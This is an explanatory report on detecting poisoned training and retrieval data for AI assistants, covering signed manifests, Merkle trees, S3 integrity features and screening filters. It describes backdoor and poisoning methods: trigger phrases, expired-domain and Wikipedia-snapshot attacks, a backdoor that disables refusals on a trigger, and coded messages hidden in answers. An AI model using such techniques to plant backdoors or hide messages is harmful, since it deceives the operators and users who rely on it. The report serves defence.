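# Detecting contaminated training and retrieval data, and validating data integrity in running AI systems

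## Contaminated data and what it means for data to be intact

Data contamination in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the presence of unwanted material in the data the system learns from or in the documents it looks up while answering. Some contamination is accidental, as when someone uploads a draft price list along with the final one. Deliberate contamination, called poisoning, aims to change what the system does. Machine-learning models take their decision logic from data, as the US National Security Agency explains in joint guidance with the FBI and Australian, New Zealand and British cyber agencies (NSA, 2025). Anyone who can change the data can therefore change the logic without changing the program code.

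OWASP, an open community that publishes software-security guidance, lists data and model poisoning among the ten main risks to applications built on large language models (LLMs). Its widely used entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, describes poisoning as manipulating pretraining, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and that a particular input, called the trigger, sets off. The model may behave normally until the trigger appears, so OWASP warns that backdoors are hard to test for.

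OWASP (2026) replaced that list in August 2026. Data and model poisoning moved from fourth to fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents for the new edition, but its announcement does not break those incidents down by risk. The fifth place is therefore best read as an informed ranking, and it is weak evidence of how often poisoning happens.

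### From the source to the answer

Suppose a company runs an assistant for its staff that answers ten questions a second, or 864,000 a day. The company keeps 1,000,000 documents in a bucket, a named container for files in Amazon S3, the storage service of Amazon Web Services. Of these documents, 250, or one in 4,000, are contaminated. Researchers used the same number to plant a backdoor in a pretraining experiment. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the company's documents at random would have about a 78% chance of finding no contaminated ones.

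A supplier pretrained the company's language model. A program ran through an enormous body of general text and adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors in predicting that text. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability of an output y for an input x as p(y | x) = ∏ p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the input and the tokens before it. A document in the training data survives in the model only as many small adjustments to the weights.

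Outsiders can alter pretraining data. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains may have lapsed, so anyone who buys one controls the content at its addresses. The NSA reports that roughly $1,000 often buys enough control of a dataset to poison it effectively, and that as little as $60 could be enough for the COYO-700M dataset. Wikipedia is vulnerable because it publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit a page just before a snapshot so that the edit is copied before a volunteer reverts it. The NSA cites an estimate that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, but this figure does not measure actual attacks.

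The supplier can also write to the weights directly. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, where the victim trains on bad data using its own procedure, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over the finished model. If either happened at the supplier, the assistant's owner would not detect it even by inspecting every file in its bucket.

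The next stage is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts the model to a particular job. The company uses its own million documents for this, but many more people can write to them than one might expect. OWASP's *Development-time threats* lists changes to data at a supplier, in transit to storage, in storage, and through the live system, and adds that an insider could make several of these changes. If the company feeds employees' conversations or ratings back into fine-tuning, every user of the assistant can write to its training data. The libraries that process the documents also run in the same environment as the data, so a malicious library could alter a file before it is used for training.

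The same documents also reach the assistant through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection of documents, called the knowledge base, for passages related to the user's question. An indexing program splits each document into passages, called chunks, and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A vector index stores the embeddings. When an employee asks a question, the system converts it into an embedding too, and a retriever finds the chunks with the closest embeddings. The system adds those chunks to the question, and the model writes its answer from them and from what its weights already contain.

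Anyone who can write to the bucket or the vector index can change what the assistant retrieves. Someone with access to the index could replace a passage there without changing the original document. The indexing program can also introduce errors without an attacker. For example, it may separate a rule from the exception in the next sentence, so that a sound document yields a misleading chunk. OWASP observes that a RAG repository serves the same purpose as training data, controlling the model's behaviour, and concludes that it needs the same security controls. In practice, a company may restrict access to its training files but let much of its staff edit the shared folder its assistant uses.

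Arzanipour and colleagues formally define poisoning in a RAG system. The attacker adds a small set of crafted documents, D_poi, to the knowledge base D, producing D′ = D ∪ D_poi, but leaves the model and the retriever unchanged. The attack succeeds for a target question q* if the retriever R returns at least one of the crafted documents, that is, if R(q*; D′) ∩ D_poi ≠ ∅. PoisonedRAG, which the paper cites, is an attack of this kind.

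The definition can overstate an attacker's success, since a model may receive a false passage and still answer correctly from the others. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker intended, is a stricter measure. The definition is also narrow because it covers only additions. An attacker can also change the assistant's answers by deleting the one page that warns against a dangerous procedure. Fendley and colleagues note that researchers studying poisoned training data have likewise paid little attention to deletion.

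### Accidents, attacks and leaked test questions

An accident and an attack can leave identical false text in a dataset. OWASP treats false facts as a security matter if someone planted them, but considers the same facts outside the security scope if they are there by mistake. The distinction makes no difference to an employee who gets a wrong answer. It matters to whoever builds the checks, because an attacker can disguise a false record to look like the records around it, which doesn't happen with a typing error. Standard data-quality checks, such as whether a value has the right format or falls in the allowed range, help somewhat against attackers, but OWASP does not consider them sufficient.

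Some poisoning is easier to detect than other poisoning. Sabotage spoils the answers to ordinary questions, so a decent set of test questions has a fair chance of exposing it. A backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger. One of OWASP's examples is a fraud detector that has learned to let through any transaction of one particular amount. According to a review by Fendley and colleagues, early attacks on language models used a meaningless string such as "cf" as the trigger, while later ones used the grammatical structure of a sentence, which a search for odd words will not find. The review also describes clean performance, which measures how well the compromised model does on data without the trigger. Attackers want it to match the original model's performance, and when it does, ordinary tests do not reveal the backdoor.

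Researchers also use the word "contamination" when questions from a test of model ability leak into the training data, which is known as benchmark contamination. The model then does well on questions it has already seen, so its score overstates how well it would do on new ones. The leaked questions may be accurate, and they need not make the assistant's answers to users any worse. Researchers find these leaks by searching for overlap between the training text and the test, but a dataset with no overlap could still contain all 250 of the company's bad documents.

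### Three questions about intact data

The word "integrity" is too broad to be helpful in this field. OWASP classes data poisoning as an integrity attack, yet a supplier can deliver a false document that nobody has ever altered. The NSA wants data managers to ensure that nobody has tampered with the data and that it is free from malicious or unwanted content, but a file can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. It is clearer to ask separately whether the bytes are unchanged, whether the origin is known and whether the content is sound.

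Stored-data integrity means the bytes are the same as when the company approved the data. The usual test uses a hash, a short fixed-length value computed from the data, which changes if any byte changes. The company records the hash at approval, computes it again later and compares the two. A mismatch shows that the data has changed, but not what changed or whether the change did any harm.

Provenance is the record of where the data came from, who changed it and how. The NSA recommends keeping it in a signed ledger that people can add to but whose existing entries they cannot alter. Such a ledger preserves false entries as well as true ones, and OWASP counts false or incomplete provenance claims among the limits of the method. Even an accurate provenance record is little evidence that the data is true. According to the NSA's guidance, content credentials, which are signed metadata attached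 to a media file, do not on their own let a consumer determine whether the content is true.

Content validity means that the data is correct and will not corrupt the system. The second condition is necessary because a document can contain only true statements and still carry a trigger phrase. Judging validity requires knowledge from outside the file, such as a second source or a person who knows the subject.

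Three cases show how the answers come apart.

| Case | Bytes unchanged since approval? | Origin known? | Content sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief alters a stored file | No | Only for the approved version | Unknown until someone examines it |
| An authorised supplier uploads a false document | Yes | Yes | No |
| An accurate document goes out of date | Yes | Yes | Not any more |

Suppose a thief has an employee's password and changes one account number in a file of payment details. Comparing the file's current hash with its original hash will detect this if the company recorded the original before the change and keeps it where the thief cannot alter it. Provenance records are less helpful here, because they will show a change made from a genuine employee's account.

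The hash works as intended on the supplier's false document, but it cannot reveal the error. The company approved the document with the error already in it, so later comparisons only confirm that the document has not changed. The provenance record correctly names the supplier, which helps the company find the supplier's other uploads once somebody has noticed the error, but it does not help anyone notice the error.

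A document can become outdated without any theft or deception. For example, a travel policy may have given the right spending limit when the company approved it, but the company has since raised the limit. A strict check on bytes can even work against the user here, because it protects the old text and raises an alarm if a colleague corrects the figure without going through approval. An expiry date in the provenance record would help if somebody enters one. Fine-tuning makes the problem worse, because the weights keep the facts as they were when training ended. Arzanipour and colleagues present RAG as a remedy for this problem, but it works only as long as somebody keeps the knowledge base current.

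### Checking while the system runs

Runtime validation means checking data or model behaviour while the system is serving users, early enough to affect the answer. An audit that finds a false document on Friday is useful, but it is too late to change the answer given to an employee who asked about the subject on Tuesday.

Retrieved documents suit this kind of check fairly well because the system holds a handful of identifiable passages before passing them to the model. It can compare them with approved versions, look up their origin or leave one out. The volume makes this difficult. If the retriever supplies five chunks for each question, the company's check has to handle 50 chunks a second, or 4.32 million a day, and any time it takes delays the answer. A detector with a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of clean items, would withhold roughly 43,000 sound passages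 a day.

A small share of bad documents can put most answers on a particular topic at risk. If all 250 bad documents concern the same supplier's invoices, they may turn up in nearly every answer about those invoices and in no others.

With contaminated weights, there is no passage to read or compare when an employee asks a question, because fine-tuning has already spread the influence of the 250 documents across the model. A hash of the weights file can confirm that this is the model the company trained, but not that the training data was clean. People also can't review the weights as they would review code, since, as OWASP notes, the numbers make no sense to the human eye. Quality control of the training data cannot undo what a trained model has already learned. At runtime, the company can only monitor the questions and answers, usually without knowing what the trigger looks like.

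The company's assistant has both problems because the same bucket feeds both routes. When someone finds a false document, the company can delete it and rebuild the vector index so that the retriever will not supply it again, but the fine-tuned model keeps whatever it learned from that document.

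## Recording the approved data with hashes, signatures and provenance

To tell whether data has changed, the company needs a trustworthy record of what it approved. This is normally a manifest, which lists the approved files and the hash of each. The company should make the manifest before it fine-tunes the model or builds the vector index, because a later one would list whatever is in the bucket by then, which may differ from what was approved.

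### From collection to the training run

Staff and suppliers first upload documents to a holding area that neither the training job nor the indexing program can read. The company records where each document came from, who uploaded it and when. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, part of Amazon's advice to customers who build machine-learning systems, also recommends recording each later change, who made it and when.

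Reviewers then examine the documents, which is the only step in the procedure that checks whether the content is valid. In joint guidance published in May 2025, the NSA, the Australian cyber agency ASD's ACSC (2025) and other partners advise organisations not to store suspicious data. A company may still want to keep rejected uploads, isolated from the training data, as evidence of what somebody tried to add.

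Once the reviewers finish, the company freezes that version of the data, and any correction goes into the next version. Otherwise, a colleague might fix a spelling mistake between hashing and training, and the hash mismatch would look the same as one caused by tampering.

A program then reads every file and computes its hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 32 bytes whatever the size of the file. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one, and trying at random would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The manifest also needs each file's name and the total number of files, because a job that checks only the files it finds won't detect that somebody has deleted one, such as a safety warning.

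The person responsible for the data now signs the manifest. The signer's software hashes the manifest and computes a digital signature from that hash using a private key, which only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the signer signed this exact manifest. An attacker who alters a document can recompute its hash and edit the manifest to match, but cannot sign the edited manifest without the private key.

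ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend quantum-resistant signatures, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. They also recommend that whoever revises the data sign the revision. A signature shows who approved the list, but it isn't evidence that the signer read the documents.

The manifest and the public key belong somewhere that people with write access to the data cannot change, such as a separate cloud account. If they were stored in the same bucket as the documents, an attacker with write access could replace the documents, manifest, signature and key together, and the check would still pass. OWASP recommends separate areas for preparing data and for training on it, each with its own access rights. Engineers who clean the documents then cannot alter the training copy.

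When training begins, the job checks the signature first. It then hashes each file's bytes as it reads them and compares the result with the manifest, because a check the night before would leave time for someone to swap a file. Guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners recommends aborting the run if the database of approved data fails its certificate check, and then auditing the whole database. These steps make sense even if only one file in a million is wrong, because an unexplained change means that somebody can write to data that was supposed to be frozen, and the company does not yet know what else they changed.

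Training jobs rarely read the original documents. A preparation program usually strips out the formatting, converts the text to tokens and packs the tokens into larger files, whose hashes will not match those of the originals. The company therefore needs a second manifest for the prepared files. This manifest should include the hash of the first manifest and the version of the preparation program. Similarly, under the joint guidance, if an engineer permanently crops or resizes an image, the result goes into the database as a new entry with the change documented.

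### One hash for a million documents

The hashes of a million documents take up 32 megabytes. A training job that reads every document can handle that easily, but it is a lot to send to a program that checks only one. A Merkle tree reduces the amount sent by combining the hashes in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains.

Suppose there are four documents with hashes h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two values end to end, the program computes

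h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄), root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄).

The company signs the root. To prove that the third document belongs to the approved set, someone supplies the document with h₄ and h₁₂. The checker hashes the document to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get the root. If the document differs from the approved version by even one byte, the result will not match the signed root.

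Each additional level doubles the number of documents the tree can hold. A tree with 19 levels of combining holds 2¹⁹ = 524,288 documents, too few for the company's million, and one with 20 levels holds 1,048,576. A proof for one document therefore contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total, plus the document's position in the tree, which the checker needs to put each hash on the correct side. Replacing a document means recomputing only the 20 hashes above it.

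The small proof is most useful when a running assistant checks a document during retrieval. It shows that the document is in the approved set, but the retriever may still have missed other approved documents relevant to the question.

### What Amazon S3 provides

With versioning turned on, S3 keeps the old copy of a file when somebody uploads a new one under the same name, and gives each copy its own version ID. The manifest should include these IDs, and the training job should request each file by name and version ID, because a request with only the name returns the newest version, which may not be the approved one.

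Object Lock prevents people from deleting or overwriting a particular version. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes for a fixed retention period. In compliance mode, nobody, including the account's root user, can delete the version before the period ends, except by deleting the whole AWS account. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock. Their requests must include an override header, but the S3 web console includes it by default, so an administrator with the permission could delete a protected version there without deliberately choosing to bypass the lock. A legal hold protects a version until someone with the relevant permission removes it.

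Object Lock does not stop anyone from adding a newer version of the file. An ordinary delete request also succeeds, but S3 keeps the locked version and adds a delete marker as the current version. A training job that requests the file by name alone would then fail to find it, although the approved bytes are still in the bucket. Object Lock therefore preserves the evidence and the good copy, but the job has to request the approved version specifically.

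S3 also computes checksums, short values for detecting changes in data. It compares the checksum sent with an upload against its own calculation and rejects the file if they differ. In April 2026, S3 added five checksum algorithms, for a total of ten (AWS, *Amazon S3 now supports five additional checksum algorithms*, 2026). Only two of the ten, SHA-256 and SHA-512, are suitable for a manifest that has to withstand an attacker. If the uploader supplies no checksum, S3 applies CRC64NVME, which is good at catching accidental damage but easy to forge. An attacker can give a file any 64-bit CRC value by adding eight chosen bytes. For MD5 and SHA-1, researchers know how to make two different files with the same checksum, so a dishonest supplier could submit the harmless one for review and swap in the other later.

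Even a strong checksum offers little protection against an attacker if the company relies on the copy S3 stores with the file, because S3 calculates a new checksum when the attacker uploads an altered document. To detect the change, the company has to compare the new checksum with the one in the signed manifest.

The ETag, an identifier that S3 attaches to each object, is not a reliable hash of the content, though people sometimes use it as one. It can be the MD5 hash of a file uploaded in one piece, depending on the encryption. For a file uploaded in parts, S3 computes the MD5 of each part, joins these values, computes the MD5 of the result and adds a dash and the number of parts, according to AWS's *Checking object integrity for data uploads in Amazon S3*. The same file can therefore have different ETags after a single upload and an upload in parts, and a script that compares them would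 report a change where there is none.

SHA-256 has a similar problem when a file is uploaded in parts. S3 stores a composite value computed from the checksums of the parts, which will not match the SHA-256 hash of the whole file in the company's manifest. Copying the object can also change the stored value without changing the data. A more serious problem occurs when the uploading software does not name the algorithm at the start but supplies a SHA-256 value at the end. AWS accepts the value without checking or storing it, so an engineer could easily believe that S3 had verified the file.

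The company can avoid these problems by hashing every file itself or by running AWS's Compute checksum job, announced in *Amazon S3 introduces a new way to verify the content of stored* (2025). The job can calculate checksums for up to billions of stored objects without downloading them. According to AWS's *Compute checksums*, it can produce whole-file values for all the supported algorithms, including SHA-256 for files uploaded in parts. AWS calls the list of objects to process a "manifest", but that list need not contain any approved hashes, so the company still has to compare the job's report with its own signed manifest. The job can run while the assistant is answering questions, but it only audits the bucket, so the assistant could still use an altered document in the meantime.

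### Datasets that change after publication

A manifest is most needed when the data is not in one place. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the prices and the Wikipedia estimate that the NSA quotes. It covers ten image datasets that consist of web addresses with labels or captions. An attacker can buy a lapsed domain and change the images at those addresses. The paper calls this split-view poisoning because the publisher and later users see different content at the same address.

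The researchers looked up every domain from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, and counted it as expired only if all four lookups failed. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. New datasets were vulnerable too. Because the publisher of COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect its images, 0.1% of them were already on expired domains on the day the dataset came out, and an attacker could have bought those domains for less than $1,000.

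An attacker can change a model's behavior by poisoning much less than 0.01% of its training data. In one experiment, researchers replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The attack changed how the model classified a chosen picture in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent succeeded more than 90% of the time.

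To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, which they answered only with a "not found" message. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one, which belonged to a domain speculator and returned advertisements. The study is strong evidence that the attack was cheap, but the researchers found no sign that anyone had carried it out.

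The defence against split-view poisoning is to publish a SHA-256 hash of each image along with its address. The downloader hashes what it receives and discards anything that does not match. This works, but it also discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still had the same hash, so the check would reject 62% of the available images. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of these. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes and would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash.

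Hashes do not help against edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot, which the researchers call frontrunning, because the false text is already there when the publisher computes the hash. At the time of the study, the program that copied English Wikipedia went through the articles in order at a fairly steady rate. An attacker could estimate when it would reach article i from the previous snapshot:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,ₚᵣₑᵥ − t₀,ₚᵣₑᵥ),

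where t₀ is the start of the snapshot and tᵢ the time at which the program copies the article. Most of these predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes, while roughly a third of reversions took more than an hour. Some smaller Wikipedias were easier targets. The median estimate for other languages was 8.2% of articles, and the highest was 25.3%. These figures assume that Wikipedia does not block the attacker or limit the number of edits, which it probably would in an attack of that size.

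The remedy is to require an attacker's edit to survive longer to end up in the snapshot. The researchers calculated that copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them, if editors take an average of 2.5 hours to spot vandalism. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Neither method catches a subtle edit that moderators consider genuine.

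Publishers have adopted hashes unevenly. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the publishers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, added SHA-256 hashes of the images. Three datasets published after their paper first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had none. This count dates from 2023, so anyone choosing a dataset today should check whether it has hashes and whether the download program uses them. FaceScrub and PubFig, two older collections of faces, had hashes from early on, but the team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. For the larger image datasets, the team added a verification option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged.

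General web crawls are harder to protect because there is no approved original to hash. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. They advise organisations not to use such data for now if they cannot check it properly. An assistant's owner usually inherits this problem from the model's supplier and cannot inspect the crawl.

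### Bills of materials, guidance and law

If the owner cannot inspect the data, the next best thing is a reliable account of what the supplier used. A bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of a product's components, can provide this. OWASP recommends using its CycloneDX format, or the machine-learning version called ML-BOM, to track where data came from and how it was changed. If the bill includes the hash of each dataset's manifest, the owner can quickly check whether its model used a dataset later found to be contaminated. The bill should also list the files that accompany the weights, such as the configuration and the tokenizer, which converts text to tokens. OWASP warns that a change to any file the model needs could alter its behaviour.

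The joint guidance goes further and says that developers of foundation models, the general models that other companies adapt, should certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data. A supplier that never looked for poisoning could honestly sign such a certificate, so customers have reason to ask for its filtering methods and test results as well.

Official advice on integrity varies in how specific it is. The joint guidance recommends hashes, signatures and a signed, append-only record of changes. AWS's page on data poisoning rates the risk of not following its advice as high and recommends trusted sources, encryption, versioned data and models, and a rollback plan, but it does not mention hashes or signatures. A company could follow all of AWS's steps and still be unable to prove that the files it trained on were the ones it approved. Encryption does not provide that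 proof, because an employee with write access can put a false document into an encrypted bucket.

The European Union's AI Act makes protection against poisoning a legal duty for high-risk systems. The fifth paragraph of *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires technical solutions to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pretrained components, but it does not prescribe a technique. A signed manifest would be useful evidence of prevention and detection, but a provider would find it hard to argue that it was enough on its own, since the data can be poisoned before anyone signs the manifest.

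This duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. An assistant that answers questions about travel expenses is unlikely to count as high-risk, but the company would need to reassess that if it started using the assistant to sort job applications.

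### Contamination that was there at approval

Suppose the company does all of this correctly, but its reviewers miss the 250 contaminated documents. The program hashes them with the other 999,750, and the data manager signs the manifest. Each contaminated document then passes every check, and its 640-byte proof is as valid as any sound document's. If a colleague corrects one of them in the bucket, the training job will reject the corrected version.

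If Object Lock is in compliance mode, the company cannot delete the 250 files before the retention period ends, even after identifying them. It must instead issue a new manifest that leaves them out, withdraw the old one, and make sure that no training job or indexing program still accepts the old signature.

The manifest helps at that point because it shows exactly which versions of the 250 files went into training. It would also have revealed a 251st file added after approval. To keep the first 250 out, the company would have had to find those files by examining the documents' contents before signing.

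## Screening a training set for contaminated records

Screening takes place in the holding area, before anyone signs the manifest. The company has a million documents there, does not know that 250 of them are contaminated, and cannot pay people to read them all. Screening methods range from a rule about who may upload documents to a trial training run. Each works only if contaminated documents differ from clean ones in a particular way, and an attacker who knows the method can try to remove that difference.

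### How few documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data by keeping the number of poisoned documents constant while the models and datasets grew. Researchers used to express the size of a poisoning attack as such a share, for example 0.1%, which made large models look fairly safe because 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

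The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. At each size, they used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio earlier research had found efficient, and they also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

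The simple backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The test measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of each model's continuations of 300 test passages. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably damaged text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200. The largest model was no more resistant than the smallest, although it had trained on over 20 times as much clean text. At the standard ratio, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

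To test whether this held for a different behaviour, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate again followed the number of poisoned samples the model had processed, and the share made little difference.

The fine-tuning runs are closer to the company's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the language-switching backdoor had a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes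 tested.

The researchers fitted a formula to the Llama results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000, so an attacker would need only about four more examples for a hundred times as much data. The formula only describes these runs, and the researchers warn that other formulas could also fit them. The number of poisoned examples needed also depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. In one set of GPT-3.5 runs, lowering the learning rate raised that number from 20 to 90.

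Suppliers train their models further after pretraining, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives a realistic version of that training. Their results therefore do not show that 250 web pages can corrupt a finished commercial assistant. When they trained the language-switching models on German questions with English answers, about 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. This test was easy for the defender because the researchers knew which behaviour to correct. They also caution that more complex behaviours may take more data to implant, and they did not try to filter out the poisoned documents. Still, their results are good evidence that the company cannot count on 999,750 sound documents to dilute 250 bad ones.

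### The base rate

Suppose the company finds a detector that catches 95% of contaminated documents and has a false positive rate of 1%. It will flag about 238 of the 250 contaminated documents and miss 12. It will also flag about 9,998 of the clean ones. The probability that a flagged document is contaminated is

(0.95 × 250) / (0.95 × 250 + 0.01 × 999,750) ≈ 0.023.

About 2.3% of the alarms are correct, because clean documents outnumber contaminated ones by 3,999 to 1. A reviewer who spent three minutes on each alarm would need more than 500 hours, or roughly 13 working weeks, to check them all. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.024%, or one false alarm per 4,200 clean documents.

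The company could also discard everything the detector flags without reading it. This may be sensible for fine-tuning, since losing 1% of the sound examples will hardly affect the model. It's a worse idea for the knowledge base, where a discarded document may be the only one that answers a question.

A detector that misses 12 poisoned documents could still stop a backdoor that needs dozens of examples. The formula for Llama gives a success rate of about 13% for 12 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000. But if the 12 documents contain false payment details and also go into the knowledge base, one of them is enough to mislead an employee.

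Running a second detector on the flagged documents would help if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. With the same two rates, it would leave about 226 contaminated documents and 100 clean ones, so 69% of the documents still flagged would be contaminated, but it would miss another 12 contaminated documents. In practice, two detectors that both react to odd wording will tend to flag the same clean documents.

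### Source rules and duplicates

The easiest checks to run ignore what a document means. Under a source rule, the company lists who may supply each kind of document and holds back anything from an unknown supplier or a newly created account. It can also limit how many documents one account may add before a person reviews them. This limit should be a fixed count rather than a percentage of the dataset. In a dataset of one million documents, an alarm set at 1% would not be triggered by an account that uploaded fewer than 10,000.

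Rules that filter documents by source work only if contaminated documents come from different places than sound ones. They won't catch contaminated documents added by an attacker using an employee's stolen password, or mistakes made by a trusted supplier.

Deduplication removes repeated documents. Exact copies have the same hash, so the company can find them with hashes it will need for the manifest anyway. To find near copies, a program breaks each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. For two documents with sets of runs A and B, it computes the overlap

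J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

and keeps only one of the two if the result exceeds a chosen threshold such as 0.8. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare in full, so practical programs first compute a short summary of each document and compare only those whose summaries partly match.

Deduplication catches an attacker who uploads the same text many times, and it limits the damage from accidents such as a faulty export that produces 200 copies of an old price list. It would probably not have caught the documents in the pretraining experiment, because each combined the opening of a different genuine document with different random gibberish, and they shared only the trigger. Deduplication can also discard sound documents, such as one of two contracts that are nearly identical except for the customer and the price.

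Each method's detection rate depends on who uploads to the company's bucket and how, so another organisation's rate would be of little use. Both methods are fast enough to check each new document as it arrives, while the assistant is answering questions.

### Filters for unusual text

A perplexity filter runs each document through a language model that the company already trusts. For a document of n tokens, it computes

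perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎)),

where p is the model's probability for each token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. The company picks a threshold from documents it knows to be sound and holds back anything above it.

Perplexity filtering relies on contaminated text being less predictable than clean text. Early defences against backdoors, from around 2021, applied this idea to single words and worked on triggers such as "cf", which make a sentence improbable. Souly and colleagues point out that real data also contains many anomalies, so such filters can produce many false positives. In a company's files, these would include part numbers, tables and error logs. The filters would also miss a well-written invoice with the wrong account number, because its perplexity is ordinary.

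Recent evidence on perplexity filters is limited. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) reports an average perplexity of 8.6 and a minimum of 6.2 for poisoned samples from its own attack, and concludes that a perplexity filter would easily remove them. But it does not give the perplexity of the surrounding clean data, and ordinary prose can fall in the same range, so these figures do not establish how well the filter would work or how much clean text it would discard.

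A simpler filter divides each word's frequency in the suspect dataset by its frequency in a reference dataset, then flags records containing words with very high ratios. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a dataset in which an attacker had inserted the made-up word "BadMagick" as a trigger. The filter found every poisoned record and flagged no clean ones. On an entirely clean dataset, though, it flagged 3.6% of the records, which would be about 36,000 documents at the company's scale. Even when tuned with a clean version of the data, the filter failed completely on a set of poisoned answers about Israeli dishes, because no individual word was unusual enough to flag.

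Other outlier filters convert each record to an embedding and look for records that lie far from the rest. One of them, Isolation Forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and flags records that end up alone after only a few splits. These filters assume that contaminated records are rare and differ in meaning from the rest. If all 250 of the company's bad documents concern one supplier's invoices, their embeddings will lie among those of the genuine invoices, so these filters will find few of them.

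### Classifiers and language models as reviewers

A quality classifier is a model trained on graded examples to sort text by how well written and useful it is. Bouaziz and colleagues ran one from NVIDIA on their poisoned data, and it rated every poisoned sample as low quality, but they do not report how much of the clean data received the same rating. The method also depends on the poison being badly written, so an attacker can evade it by writing well or having a language model do it.

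A general-purpose language model can examine content more flexibly. Draganov and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini, which first processed 1,000 records and listed suspicious themes, then went through the whole dataset and removed the records that matched them. It found all the "BadMagick" records. Its false positive rate was 6.0% on that dataset and 7.8% on a clean one, though the researchers attribute the first figure to records that lacked the trigger but were objectionable in other ways.

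Even if the reviewing model caught every contaminated document, a false positive rate of 6.0% would produce about 60,000 false alarms alongside the 250 correct ones. The model may do better on travel policies than on that dataset, but the company would have to test it on its own documents to find out.

The reviewing model did much better when the researchers described the attack in its instructions. It caught all the records about Israeli dishes without a false positive. In a dataset containing facts about Hitler, which can make a model trained on them adopt his persona, it caught every record about him and flagged only 0.07% of the clean records. When the researchers gave a stronger model, GPT-5, the codebook for messages hidden in the choice of harmless answers, it removed all 1,035 coded records and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

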